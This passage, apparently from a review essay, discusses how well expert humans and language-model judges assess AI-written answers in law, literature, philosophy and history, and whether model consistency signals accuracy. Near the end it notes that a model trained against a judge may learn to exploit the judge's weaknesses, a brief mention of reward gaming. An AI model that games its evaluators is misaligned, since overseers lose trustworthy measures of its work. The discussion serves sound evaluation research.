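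The professors varied widely around these averages. One won 51% of comparisons with the models, and another won 3%. On the Elo scale, the models were about 8 points behind the strongest professor and about 600 points ahead of the weakest. The share of answers flagged for harm ranged from 1% for one professor to almost 40% for another. Excluding the professor with the most flags, the other fifteen still averaged about 10%.

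The conditions were realistic for a professor with students waiting, but the results do not show how the models would compare with a professor who had an hour and a library. The judges also knew the study compared professors with AI, so some probably tried to guess which answers were the AI's. If they favoured answers they thought a colleague had written, the models' true lead would be larger than the measured one.

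### Style, or a shared standard?

Judges can prefer an answer because it is longer or better presented. Salinas and colleagues tried to limit this by telling the models to write 50 to 108 words, a range they took from the professors' sample answers, and by standardising the formatting. They measured seven features of each answer, including its length, how easy it was to read, and how confident it sounded. Only length had a significant positive association with winning, and answers that were easier to read won less often.

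The researchers next predicted the result of each comparison from these seven features alone. The models won more often than predicted, which Salinas and colleagues take as evidence that the professors were responding at least partly to content. That seems likely, but the features are crude. The measure of support for students, for example, is based partly on the number of question marks. A well-written, well-organized explanation could win on presentation without scoring highly on any of the seven.

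Salinas and colleagues also argue that the professors' agreement reflects a shared professional standard. On pairs that at least two professors had seen, agreement was generally well above the lowest level possible given Gemini's win rate.

Two judges who each choose the model's answer three times in four, but otherwise choose independently, will agree on 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5%, of the pairs. The professors agreed on about 77% of the pairs for policy questions, 68% for recalling cases, and 65% for both doctrine and invented facts. Their agreement was clearly above 62.5% on policy, but only slightly above it on invented facts. Some of the extra agreement may come from very weak answers, which judges can both reject even if they have different ideas of a very good one.

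The professors do seem to share some standard, at least on policy questions, but it may be one that only a fairly small group holds. Only sixteen of the sixty professors who had recently taught from the casebook took part, and the casebook's three authors also co-wrote the study. The researchers accept that they measured these particular teachers' standard.

### From ninety words to an essay

Salinas and colleagues compare law to history and philosophy, where two opposing answers can both be good. But the professors who wrote their questions labelled 24 of the 40 as having a clear answer, including eight of the ten about invented facts. They labelled only ten as unclear because the law was vague, conflicting or silent. The models' advantage was similar on those ten, which is encouraging, but the sample is small.

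A tutoring answer of about 90 words also avoids most of the difficulties of extended interpretation. The judge can keep two such answers in mind at once, and the writer has little room to misquote a source, contradict an earlier point or ignore an awkward passage. The professors were choosing what to give a first-year student, so they had reason to prefer a clear statement of the standard view, whereas a critic reading a long essay may want a different one. The study is good evidence that models can briefly explain established material to specialists' satisfaction, but weak evidence about whether they can sustain a new reading of a novel.

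Judges of long essays may also favour a conclusion they already believe, such as that James's ghosts are real. Researchers could reduce this risk by pairing essays that defend the same reading, so that the judge has to choose on the evidence and argument. Similarly, the experts who rated critiques for the LMCA dataset could compare several critiques of the same position. But pairing essays that defend the same reading could not show which reading is better supported.

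### When the right answer is known

None of this shows whether people prefer arguments for true conclusions. Marcoci, Webb and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments*, using problems with correct answers, such as syllogisms, visual puzzles and identifying where a photograph was taken. Teams wrote 279 arguments for their answers. Other people then judged which of two arguments about the same problem better justified its answer.

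When the two answers differed in accuracy, novices chose the argument for the more accurate one 62.2% of the time and experts did so 74.4% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The novices were 218 online workers. The experts were six people with postgraduate training in logic or the psychology of reasoning, and they judged only nine of the seventeen problems. On arguments that both groups judged, the figures were 66% for novices and 76% for experts, so part of the original gap came from the choice of problems.

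The experts did well on most of the nine problems but failed on one about probability. A mystery person belongs to one of two groups of 100 people. In group A, 20% have a flying licence, and in group B, 60% do. The person has no licence, and the teams had to estimate the probability that they are in group A. There are 80 people without a licence in group A and 40 in group B, so the answer is 80/120, or about 67%. One team explained this in a few lines. Another team wrote out Bayes' theorem in full and got 25%, because it calculated the probability for a person with a licence.

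Experts preferred the argument for the more accurate answer to this problem only 44% of the time, and novices 52%. Very few teams had solved it, so the experts often had to compare two wrong arguments. Even so, the two examples show how a mistaken argument can look more rigorous than a correct one. The same could easily happen with an essay that cites a lot of theory but misreads the passage.

Judges can also have a better reason for preferring a wrong answer. A judge who picks a well-reasoned argument for a slightly wrong answer over a badly explained correct guess has followed the instructions, so 74.4% doesn't quite measure how often the experts judged well. The figure probably overstates how well experts would judge contested questions, because these experts could work out many of the answers themselves and then look for the argument that matched, which nobody can do for a question such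 as why the men of Reserve Police Battalion 101 killed.

Marcoci and colleagues also checked whether preferences were circular, as when someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Among the experts, 90.35% of sets of three arguments were consistently ordered, compared with 73.9% among the novices. The researchers conclude that preferences are generally consistent, but tossing a coin for each comparison would make 75% of sets consistent, because only two of the eight possible outcomes are circular. The novices' figure is therefore no evidence of a consistent order, while the experts' figure is fairly good evidence of one.

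### Preferences against rubrics

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared preferences directly with rubric scores in *JudgmentBench*. The team, which includes two of the researchers from the law professors study, took 30 tasks that commercial lawyers do, such as drafting a client email or outlining a reply to a motion. For each task, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote documents at three levels, "excellent", "good" and "intermediate", following instructions on how much depth, precision, completeness, clarity, judgement and nuance to show. The researchers therefore had an intended quality ranking that did not depend on either method of judging.

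Fifty-one lawyers took part. For each task, a lawyer either used a rubric that legal experts had written for that task to score three documents, one from each level, or compared the same three documents in pairs. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences.

| | Pairwise preference | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons that matched the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Correlation with the intended order after pooling the lawyers' judgements | 0.908 | 0.150 |
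| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

A rubric comparison matches the intended order if the better document gets the higher score, and a tie counts as half a match. Guessing would give 50%, so the rubric hardly helped the lawyers tell the levels apart.

The correlation of 0.908 makes the lawyers' individual preferences look more reliable than they were. About seventeen lawyers compared each pair of levels on each task. If each lawyer independently has a 67% chance of choosing correctly, a majority of seventeen will be right about 93% of the time. A researcher can therefore rely on the pooled preferences to rank three models, but should expect one lawyer's choice between two documents to be wrong about a third of the time. These figures assume that the intended order is correct.

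The experiment measured how well each method recovered that order, not how reliable each method was. Yang and colleagues had generated 50 versions of each document, so two lawyers almost never compared the same pair. They therefore could not properly test whether lawyers agreed more when comparing than when scoring.

The rubrics may have been at fault. On individual criteria, about three quarters of the comparisons between documents from different levels were ties. A rubric that mostly checks whether a document makes certain points will not distinguish documents that all make them, even if one explains them much better. A different rubric might have distinguished them. Still, checklists for literary essays could have the same problem, because the quality of an explanation often matters more in those essays than its presence.

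Each comparison took less than half as long as each score, but the number of pairs grows faster than the number of documents. Three documents make three pairs, six make 15, and ten make 45. At the lawyers' median speeds, comparing every pair would take about as long as scoring every document if there were six documents, and nearly twice as long if there were ten. Researchers can skip some comparisons by assuming that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Marcoci and colleagues calculated that they could rank 100 arguments this way with about 2,000 judgements, instead of the 4,950 needed to compare every pair once. When they tried this method with two experts' choices, the ranking correlated at 0.94 with the ranking from all the experts' comparisons, but with one expert's choices the correlation fell to 0.47.

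Choosing between two answers also leaves no record of why one won. If a historian marks an essay down for ignoring contrary testimony, the author knows what to fix and other historians can check the criticism. Yang and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for example by letting judges consult a rubric before they choose.

### How much of the preference is length?

In *JudgmentBench*, the documents from the higher level were almost always longer, so always picking the longer document would have matched the intended order 99.3% of the time, far more often than the lawyers did. To find out how much length had influenced the lawyers, the researchers asked twelve of them to judge 300 comparisons again, after Claude had rewritten the weaker documents to be longer than the excellent ones. The lawyers had originally preferred the excellent document in 70.3% of these comparisons, but now preferred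 it in only 43.7%.

If being longer helps a document as much as being shorter hurts it, excellent documents would be preferred 57% of the time when both documents are the same length, halfway between these figures. Length would then account for about two thirds of the original advantage over guessing. The remaining advantage is not much larger than the rubric's, but the two figures come from different sets of comparisons, and length may have raised the rubric scores too.

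Yang and colleagues rightly do not call all of this bias, because a longer legal analysis may cover more exceptions, and the rewriting may have improved the weaker documents as well as lengthening them. Lawyers with at least 20 years in practice matched the intended order in only 55.7% of their comparisons, while those with three years or less matched it in 74.6%. The senior group had only seven lawyers and the junior group three, so this could be chance. But perhaps the senior lawyers were less impressed by length, or had a different idea of good work from the one in Claude's instructions.

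Members of the public also tend to vote for longer answers. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) reports that length influenced preferences more than headings, bold text or lists did. *RSI Arena* (2026), which also ranks models by people's votes, found that people prefer longer and more heavily formatted answers, although the estimate for length in the first of its two stages was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

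Leaderboards often correct for this by adding style to the Bradley-Terry model:

log odds that A wins = θA − θB + γ × (difference in style)

Here γ measures how strongly judges favour a feature such as length, and the strengths estimate what people would choose if the answers had the same style. The correction works well for padding but less well for scholarship, where an essay may be longer because it quotes the passages that count against its thesis. If better essays tend to be longer for such reasons, the correction can remove some of the quality the researcher wanted to measure. Asking every writer for the same number of words avoids part of the problem, though it penalises readings that need more space.

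### Blind comparisons in philosophy and literature

*Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023) describes a blind test of philosophical writing. The researchers trained GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett ten questions and collected four answers to each from the model. Twenty-five experts on his work tried to pick Dennett's answer from the five. They were right 51% of the time. Guessing would have given 20%, and the researchers had expected 80%. On two questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's.

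The test has ground truth, because Dennett either wrote an answer or did not. But it measures whether experts can recognise his answers, not whether his answers are better. An expert might spot Dennett by a favourite example and still think the model's argument was clearer. Telling AI text from human text has remained difficult with newer models. The review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) includes a study in which 63 university lecturers correctly identified 57% of AI-generated academic texts and 64% of human ones.

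Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, asked about one aspect of quality. They used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947), which retells a trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles. GPT-4 rewrote the story in 30 of these styles, and 556 people chose which version matched each style better, GPT-4's or Queneau's in Barbara Wright's English translation.

| What readers saw | Chose GPT-4's version |
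|---|---|
| No information about the author | 55.3% |
| Correct labels | 47.8% |
| Labels the wrong way round | 61.5% |

Swapping the labels moved the result by 13.7 percentage points, although the passages stayed the same. That shift is more than twice the 5.3 points by which GPT-4's versions beat an even split in the blind test. This makes it hard to interpret any comparison of human and AI essays in which the judges can see the authors' names. Choosing the passage that better fits a description such as "Cockney" is also a much narrower task than choosing the better reading of a novel.

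Blinding has to last until the judges have recorded their choices. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), expert writers learned that they had preferred AI prose to human prose. Some began to question their criteria for good writing, and many lost confidence that they could tell the two apart. A writer who revised a choice at that point might have noticed a real weakness in the AI's prose, or might only have been reacting to learning that an AI wrote it.

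## Can language models replace expert judges?

Human assessors must mark another 236 answers for each model added to the LALA benchmark. To save this labour, researchers often ask a language model to mark answers instead. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* that a model judge takes less than a thousandth of the time and money that non-expert human graders need. But a model's marks are only useful if they resemble those that experts would have given.

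### Setting up a judge

To have a language model judge an answer, a researcher writes a prompt that includes the answer and describes the task, the criteria, the scale and the form of the reply. The prompt may also include a reference answer. For essays from the Thai bar examination, *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) gave each model judge and three human examiners the question, the official marking regulation, an ideal answer and the candidate's essay.

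Elaborate prompts may not make a language model's marks more accurate. Dev and colleagues compared five marking methods on student essays, biology tasks and a safety test. A single prompt containing the whole rubric worked best, while splitting the rubric into finer criteria tended to make the marks less accurate. None of these tasks was literary or historical interpretation, so researchers in those fields would have to repeat the comparison.

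The researcher also chooses how to sample the judge's replies. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice. At a temperature of 0 the model always picks the most probable word, so its marks hardly vary from run to run. At higher temperatures they vary more, and researchers usually average the marks from several runs. Averaging reduces random variation but leaves consistent mistakes. A judge that gives high marks to weak arguments in confident prose will probably do so on every run.

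Researchers validate a model judge by comparing its marks with experts' marks on a sample of answers. Gao and colleagues tested six models this way for their benchmark on the Chinese imperial examinations. They chose DeepSeek-R1, whose marks had the highest average correlation with the historians', at 0.77. Picking the best of six partly rewards luck, so it is safer to measure the chosen judge again on new answers.

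Choosing the model judge that agrees most closely with a panel can also discard a legitimate minority view. Some candidates in the Thai study reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law, and the regulation does not specify how to mark this. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 out of 10, and the third gave them 1 or 2. None of the 26 model judges consistently marked like the third examiner. If one had, its lower agreement with the panel would have counted against it. The study covered only 15 answers, but critics who disagree about James's ghosts could easily produce the same pattern.

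### Right about the systems, wrong about the answers

Suppose three AI systems each write 100 short essays on *The Turn of the Screw*. Experts would accept 80 of system A's essays, 60 of B's and 40 of C's. A model judge rejects 30% of the essays experts would accept and accepts 30% of those they would reject.

| System | Good essays | Good essays accepted | Bad essays accepted | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
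| A | 80 | 56 | 6 | 62 |
| B | 60 | 42 | 12 | 54 |
| C | 40 | 28 | 18 | 46 |

The judge ranked the systems correctly, although it was wrong about 90 of the 300 essays. Similarly, LALA's human and model rankings matched closely.

The order is right because the judge makes errors at the same rate for every system. If the judge were instead biased toward C's style and accepted 60% of C's bad essays, it would accept 64 of C's essays (28 good and 36 bad), and the worst system would rank first.

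*LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model as a judge of literature reviews on AI research. The study recruited 105 people with experience of writing AI papers to compare anonymous reviews on topics they knew, then gave 500 of the comparisons to Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. On overall usefulness, the model agreed with the experts 61% of the time, with half credit where the experts had no preference. Pairs of experts agreed with each other 86% of the time.

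Even so, the experts and the model ranked the nine AI systems in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of about 0.97 based on the published ratings. But the comparisons also included drafts by people, which the experts ranked first and the model ranked eighth out of ten. Anyone who had checked the model's judgments only on AI systems would have trusted it and been badly misled about how AI reviews compare with human ones.

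### Ninety poems

*Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?* (Sawicki, Grześ and colleagues, 2025) provides the most favourable evidence from literature. The study used 90 poems from an earlier study: 30 from *Poetry*, a prestigious magazine, 30 from magazines that pay $5 to $10 a poem, and 30 from an amateur forum where nobody had praised them. Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model, read 15 poems at a time, five from each source, scored them from 1 to 5 and listed them from best to worst. Sawicki and colleagues repeated this with 100 different sets and ranked the poems by their average position.

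Claude's quality ranking of the 90 poems correlated with publication venue at 0.87, and OpenAI's GPT-4o reached 0.82. The poems form three equal groups, so a correlation of 0.87 means that at most 16 were in the wrong third of Claude's list. Both correlations come from pooled results, with each poem appearing in about 17 sets. When Claude read each poem alone and had to guess its source, it was right 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

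The non-expert readers in the earlier study did much worse. Their best correlation with venue was 0.38, for novelty. For quality it was −0.33, so they tended to prefer the amateur poems. Readers who could not judge poetry would have scored near zero, so the negative correlation suggests that their taste differed from the editors'. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) offers some support for this from short stories, where a group of mostly experts gave more weight to the development of themes, expressive style and changes of emotion.

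So the result depends on whether venue is a fair standard. Sawicki and colleagues defend it by comparing poetry magazines with research journals, where the prestigious ones generally publish better work. That is plausible for averages, because editors at *Poetry* examine submissions closely. But they also have a house taste, and may reject a good poem that does not suit it. The easiest part of the task was probably spotting the amateur poems, which the earlier researchers had chosen for their lack of praise. Claude separated published from unpublished work much better than it separated the two kinds of magazine. On a scale from 15 points for first place in a set to 1 for last, its rankings gave the *Poetry* poems an average of 11.7, the minor magazines' poems 9.1 and the forum's poems 3.3.

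The results call for further caution because the models could apparently see the poets' names, as the prompts told them to list each poem by author and title. The Consensual Assessment Technique, which inspired the study, requires judges not to know who made the work. The models may also have recognised a poet, or a published poem from their training data.

The other problem is that Claude gave contradictory scores. It scored poems on innovativeness, which the prompt defined as being unlike other poems the judge had seen, and on similarity to other poems, which is the opposite. The *Poetry* poems should have scored high on one and low on the other, but they averaged 10.8 points for innovativeness and 11.2 for similarity, against 4.3 and 4.1 for the forum poems. Both scores seem to reflect the same general impression, unless Claude interpreted "similar to other poems" as "like a proper poem".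 A critic who asked such a judge to mark evidence and originality separately might likewise get two scores that reflect a single impression.

*Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026), a study of historical revisionism in models' answers, reports a smaller favourable result. Five people and several model judges assessed 30 responses. Agreement between the people's majority verdict and the models' was 0.72 on Gwet's AC1, while the people agreed with one another at only 0.56. This is encouraging, but a majority verdict cancels out some individual errors, so the 0.72 would probably be the higher figure even if the models were no better than the people.

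### Reading between the lines of an interview

The evidence for using language models as judges is weaker when they have to assess an interpretation. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) used 712 excerpts from interviews with eight mathematics teachers. Five models each wrote one sentence per excerpt on what the speaker was trying to express. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an old model, scored the sentences with ready-made measures from Amazon's cloud service, including faithfulness, correctness and coherence. Trained people rated 60 of the sentences for accuracy, nuance and coherence, with three raters for each sentence.

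The judge's ranking of the five models correlated with the human ranking at 0.60, but with only five models, a correlation that high could easily arise by chance (p = 0.28). The judge's coherence measure was useless for single sentences, because 59 of the 60 got full marks.

The largest disagreements are more informative, because they show the judge penalising a good inference and rewarding a bad one that stayed on topic. When one speaker said, "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot", a model described the speaker as astonished. The human raters gave this description 4.89 out of 5, but the judge gave it 2 for faithfulness because the astonishment was not explicitly stated. Another speaker said little more than "Mmm, for math teacher. Yeah, okay", which a model turned into a description of extensive experience as an educator. The judge gave this 5, while the human raters gave it 2.22.

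The judge's instructions may be part of the problem. Under Amazon's definition of faithfulness, the judge looks for unsupported information, which suits a summary better than an interpretation. Han and colleagues did not give the judge the rubric that the people used, so they cannot show how much a better prompt would have helped. But a researcher who applied the same ready-made measure to literary criticism would have the same problem, because an interpretation has to add something to the words on the page.

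Han and colleagues recommend using model judges only to eliminate weak systems before people compare the rest. In their study, the people and the judge agreed on the bottom two systems, but this was not a demanding test because one of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, often stopped mid-sentence.

### The Counterexample Game

Philosophers often test a definition by looking for a case that it gets wrong. If somebody defines a game as an activity done for fun, a critic can point to a professional poker player who is not enjoying the game. The first person then repairs the definition, and the critic tries again. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had models play both roles for 20 concepts, such as friend, weed and lying.

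Five experts (the philosopher Drucker, the linguist Mahowald and three philosophy graduate students) checked 60 of the counterexamples. On average they judged 32% of them valid, while Claude Opus 4.5 judged 60% of the same counterexamples valid.

Opus accepted counterexamples more readily than the experts did. Of the 300 comparisons between Opus and an individual expert, 108 were disagreements, and in 96 of these Opus had accepted a counterexample that the expert rejected. A standard measure of agreement would not show this difference. Opus agreed with the experts' majority verdict at a kappa of 0.42, while pairs of experts agreed at between 0.10 and 0.38, so by that measure alone Opus would seem a good member of the panel.

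Individual experts agreed with 90% of Opus's rejections of counterexamples but only 47% of its acceptances. Drucker and Mahowald therefore treat the validity rates based on Opus's judgments of the rest of their data as upper limits.

In one case, the counterexample was children's make-believe with no fixed rules, which the current definition did not count as a game. Four of the five experts thought the definition was right. Opus called the counterexample valid, adding that developmental psychologists and game theorists regard such play as a game. The experts gave much shorter reasons, such as "classic!" for a case they liked. But a longer, sensible explanation does not show that a judgement is right. *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (Mathew, Taher and colleagues, 2026) found that models' marks fitted the feedback they wrote but agreed rather weakly with human marks.

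The gap of 96 to 12 is too lopsided to come from unrelated disagreements about hard cases. Opus seems to have had a lower standard for what counts as a counterexample, and it may have favoured its own work, since it had written all 60 counterexamples. Still, nobody can prove that the four experts were right about make-believe. Ordinary speakers do call it a game, and Opus may have had the better case on that example. The experts also disagreed among themselves about whether a mother who tells her child "You left the milk out again" is accusing the child of something.

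Model judges may also be too lenient outside philosophy. *HistoriQA-ThirdRepublic* (2026) tested a model judge on answers about French parliamentary debates. When given the source documents, the judge agreed with a human expert on all 20 answers that the expert had marked correct, but much less often on those marked incorrect. This doesn't support the study's conclusion that the judge is highly reliable when it classifies an answer as correct, because a judge that accepted every answer would also agree with the expert on all 20 correct ones.

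### Training a judge on expert ratings

If a language model judges poorly because its standards are wrong, examples of experts' choices might correct them. Zhao and colleagues added such examples to the prompt, selecting ones that resembled the reviews being judged. The correlation between the model's ranking and the experts' rose from 0.467 to 0.792. They warn that a model calibrated this way could learn from its examples to favour fashionable topics and familiar styles.

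*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* goes further and changes the model itself, using the expert ratings of philosophical critiques in the LMCA dataset. The researchers asked Qwen 3.6-27B, an Alibaba model, to rate each critique with a single digit from 0 to 9. They did not let it reason first. Instead of taking the digit it would have written, they read off the probability it gave to each digit and calculated the average. If the model gives 6 a probability of 50%, 7 a probability of 30% and 8 a probability of 20%, its rating is

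0.5 × 6 + 0.3 × 7 + 0.2 × 8 = 6.7

This gives the same rating every time and makes training simpler. The experts had written few explanations for their ratings, but the researchers could now train on the ratings alone. They rewarded the model for giving a high probability to the expert's digit and smaller probabilities to the digits close to it. If they had trained only on the average, the model could have matched a mid-scale rating by splitting its probability between 0 and 9.

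Before training, Qwen's ranking error was only slightly higher without reasoning (0.108) than with it (0.100). Training then reduced the error on unseen critiques in all five ways the researchers divided the data. It closed about half the gap between Qwen and Claude Opus 4.8, which was still the better judge.

Most of the improvement was in recognising bad critiques. The table covers critiques that the expert rated 0.1 or lower out of 1, all from one of the five test sets.

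| Worthless critiques | Number | Qwen's mean rating before training | Rated 0.9 or more before | Rated 0.9 or more after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by models | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| Written by people | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

The trained model must have become better at telling the critiques apart, because its ranking error fell. Marking every critique down could also have produced the 0% rate, but it would not have reduced the ranking error, which depends on the order of the critiques. With only 58 model-written critiques, a true rate of up to about 5% could still produce a count of zero.

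The untrained model may have rated critiques by other models too highly because of their fluent, confident style, and training may have taught it to discount that style. The gap between 29% and 10% may instead come from how Cooper and colleagues built the dataset. They used model judges to choose which model-written critiques to include and deliberately kept some that the judges overrated, so the worthless critiques by models were partly selected for their ability to fool a judge.

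The researchers tested whether the trained model relied on style by giving it reworded critiques and Mandarin translations. It still outperformed the untrained model on the reworded critiques. In Mandarin, it did worse than the untrained model on two of the five test sets, possibly because training stopped too early. In a follow-up on one test set, the Mandarin error fell from 0.098 before training to 0.084 after three passes through the data and 0.055 after twelve.

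These checks make it unlikely that the model had just memorised the wording of good and bad critiques. They do not show that it follows the arguments, because rewording and translation leave other clues in place, such as length, the number of points and the kind of objection. The untrained model's ratings also hardly changed under rewording, even though it often gave worthless critiques top marks.

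A stronger test would vary the reasoning in a critique while keeping the style the same. For example, the two critiques of the argument about Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are similar in tone, but one places the hidden "ought" in the wrong premise. Researchers could write many such pairs and check whether the judge prefers the sound critique in each. Even a judge that passed would presumably have learned any blind spots Emery Cooper has, since she gave most of the ratings.

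### Does a judge favour its own work?

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own answers too highly. It is hard to measure because a model that prefers its own answer may be right. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares the judge's scores for its own answers with trusted scores for the same answers. A judge may also choose its own wrong answer only because the problem is too hard for it to tell which answers are wrong. To account for this, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compares how often a judge chooses its own wrong answers with how often it chooses wrong answers from another model of similar ability, and counts only the difference as bias.

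Neither method transfers easily to interpretation, where nobody can say for certain which answers are wrong. Researchers can instead compare the judge with outside judges. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) did so in medicine and found that every model ranked its own answer higher than the outside judges did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias. Removing the rubric did not weaken it, and the study suggests that better rubrics will do little to control it.

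*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result on a task with no correct answer. The judges evaluated selections that models had made instead of text that models had written, so writing style could not influence them. When the researchers hid who had made each selection, the judges showed no preference for their own. When the researchers added labels, the judges raised the scores of selections labelled as their own and lowered the scores of those labelled as another's, even when the labels were false.

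The two results are compatible if judges respond both to labels and to familiar writing. Removing the labels would then leave some of the bias, because judges would still recognise the writing. The size of the bias also varies between judges. On one set of questions, *UDA* (2025) found that some models overrated their own answers by up to 90% relative to other judges, while others underrated theirs by up to 38%, so no single correction will work for every judge. Researchers may also need to avoid judges from the same developer as the models under test, because some studies reviewed in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges favour related models.

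When only a model has marked a piece of work, it is impossible to tell whether a high score reflects the work's quality or the model's bias. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 gave full marks, 27 out of 27, to 19 of 20 model-written essays. It gave students' essays an average of 18.2, while human graders gave them 13.95. The model that wrote the essays had received advice based on the marking rubric, so its essays may well have been very good, but GPT-4.1 may instead have given higher marks to prose that resembled its own. The human graders could have settled the matter by spending a few hours marking the model-written essays.

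### When to use a model judge

Using a language model as a judge is most defensible when ranking systems over many answers, provided that experts have checked some answers from every system. An overall check is not enough, because the model may score one system's style higher than another's. If the comparison includes human writing, experts must check some of that too.

Experts should check the judge on the same kind of question it will mark. Good results on school essays, or on whether an answer contains a date, don't show that it can mark readings of Henry James. The researcher should report how often the judge accepts answers that experts reject and how often it rejects answers they accept, since a single correlation or kappa can hide a one-sided error as large as Opus's. Where the experts disagree, the researcher should compare the judge with each of them separately as well as with the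 majority.

A language model used as a judge should not grade its own answers, and preferably not those of related models. Researchers should hide who wrote each answer from the judge, though this will remove only part of the bias.

A language model judge is better at rejecting single answers than at approving them. If its errors resemble those in the Counterexample Game, a scholar can let it discard the weakest answers, check a sample of those for good answers wrongly rejected, and then read everything it accepted. This saves less work than full automation. The scholar also needs to watch for original readings among the discarded answers, because a judge that applies criteria as literally as the one that marked the interviews may class them as unsupported.

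These checks go out of date. If a developer trains a model to score well with a particular judge, the model may learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses, and validation on older answers would not reveal this. The researchers who trained Qwen hope that judges like theirs will eventually help to train other models, and they expect this kind of exploitation to be a major problem. To keep the checks current, experts would have to mark new answers throughout the training.

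## Does consistency or agreement among models show that they are right?

To check a model judge, experts have to keep marking new answers as the models change. Researchers would save much of this work if they could tell how reliable a model is from its answers alone. One way is to test whether a model's answers are consistent with each other, and another is to test whether several models give the same answer. Neither test requires anyone to decide which answer is correct, so researchers can use both on contested questions.

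### Two probabilities that cannot both be right

Suppose a model gives a 40% probability that the governess in *The Turn of the Screw* imagines the ghosts. In a separate conversation, it gives a 50% probability that she imagines them because she is sexually repressed, as Edmund Wilson argued. Wilson's reading is one way she could be imagining them, so it cannot be more probable than the claim that she imagines them at all. A tester can see that the model has made a mistake without deciding whether the ghosts are real.

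ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains), one of the three tests in the Conceptual Reasoning Index, looks for contradictions like this. Cooper and colleagues give the example of asking a model for the probability of A, and another instance of the same model for the probability of A and B together. The answers should satisfy

P(A) ≥ P(A and B)

Other items ask the model to rank options by preference. Models wrote nearly 14,000 of these constraints, covering 18 types, and an automated process checked them. The researchers then checked and approved 567 (about 4%), and only those count towards the index.

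People need to check the constraints because a constraint can be wrong. For example, the two readings of Karen Blixen's old woman can both be right. If a tester assumed that only one could be right, they would require the probabilities a model gives the two readings to add up to no more than 100%. The test would then penalise a model for sensibly accepting both. Kato (2026) warns in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* that if a logical relation is stated wrongly, even a statistically valid test refutes the wrong thing.

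If the constraint is right, the size of a contradiction sets a minimum for the error. In the example about the governess, the model answered 40% and 50%. Changing both answers to 45% would make them consistent, and any other consistent pair would change at least one of them by more than 5 percentage points. At least one answer must therefore be off by 5 points or more, though the test cannot identify which.

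In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) measure contradictions by imagining someone who bets against the model. The bettor buys a bet on the first claim for 40p and sells a bet on the second for 50p, where each bet pays £1 if its claim is true. The bettor is sure to keep the 10p difference, because whenever they have to pay out on Wilson's reading, they also win the other bet. A set of bets that guarantees a profit is called a Dutch book.

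A model whose answers never contradict each other can still be completely wrong. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150%. The forecaster's probabilities are perfectly consistent but useless. A model could likewise adopt one bad theory of James's novella and answer every question in line with it. Kato proves that some inconsistent answers guarantee a minimum amount of miscalibration, meaning a mismatch between stated probabilities and how often the claims turn out true. But a model that passes a test for such inconsistencies may still be miscalibrated.

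### Do consistent models make better forecasts?

Consistency might still be a useful sign of accuracy if the two usually go together. Andrews and Sarkar tested this with share prices, where the outcomes are soon known. On each of 100 occasions, they showed models the past 60 days of a share's returns and asked, in separate sessions, for the probability of each of 14 overlapping outcomes for the next day. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2% of the total stake for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 20% for Mistral Small 3.2.

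The more consistent of the 15 models also tended to make more accurate forecasts, and the two rankings correlated at 0.91. This is good evidence that a very inconsistent model is probably a worse forecaster. However, of the 105 pairs of models, 101 clearly differed in consistency, while only 32 clearly differed in accuracy.

The correlation between consistency and accuracy could arise simply because stronger models do better at both. It does not show that making a model more consistent would make it more accurate, and training can improve one without the other.

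### Decisive but pliable

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small Google model, Gemma-4 4B, to argue about moral dilemmas, hoping that a model that argued better would also judge better. A larger model extracted the dilemmas from four classic works. A logic program confirmed that in 156 of them a person could fulfil either of two duties but not both, so the small model could not escape the dilemma by proposing a compromise.

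For each dilemma, the small model wrote eight arguments from the perspective of an assigned ethical theory, such as utilitarianism. The same model then compared all 28 pairs, reading each pair in both orders. If its preference changed with the order, the comparison counted as a tie. The researchers used these results, without any human judgments, to score each argument and then trained the model to write more like the winners.

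They then tested the model on moral questions that it had not seen in this training.

| What the tests measured | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Changed its verdict when the options changed places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Gave indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sided with whoever was telling the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepted the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Chose the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

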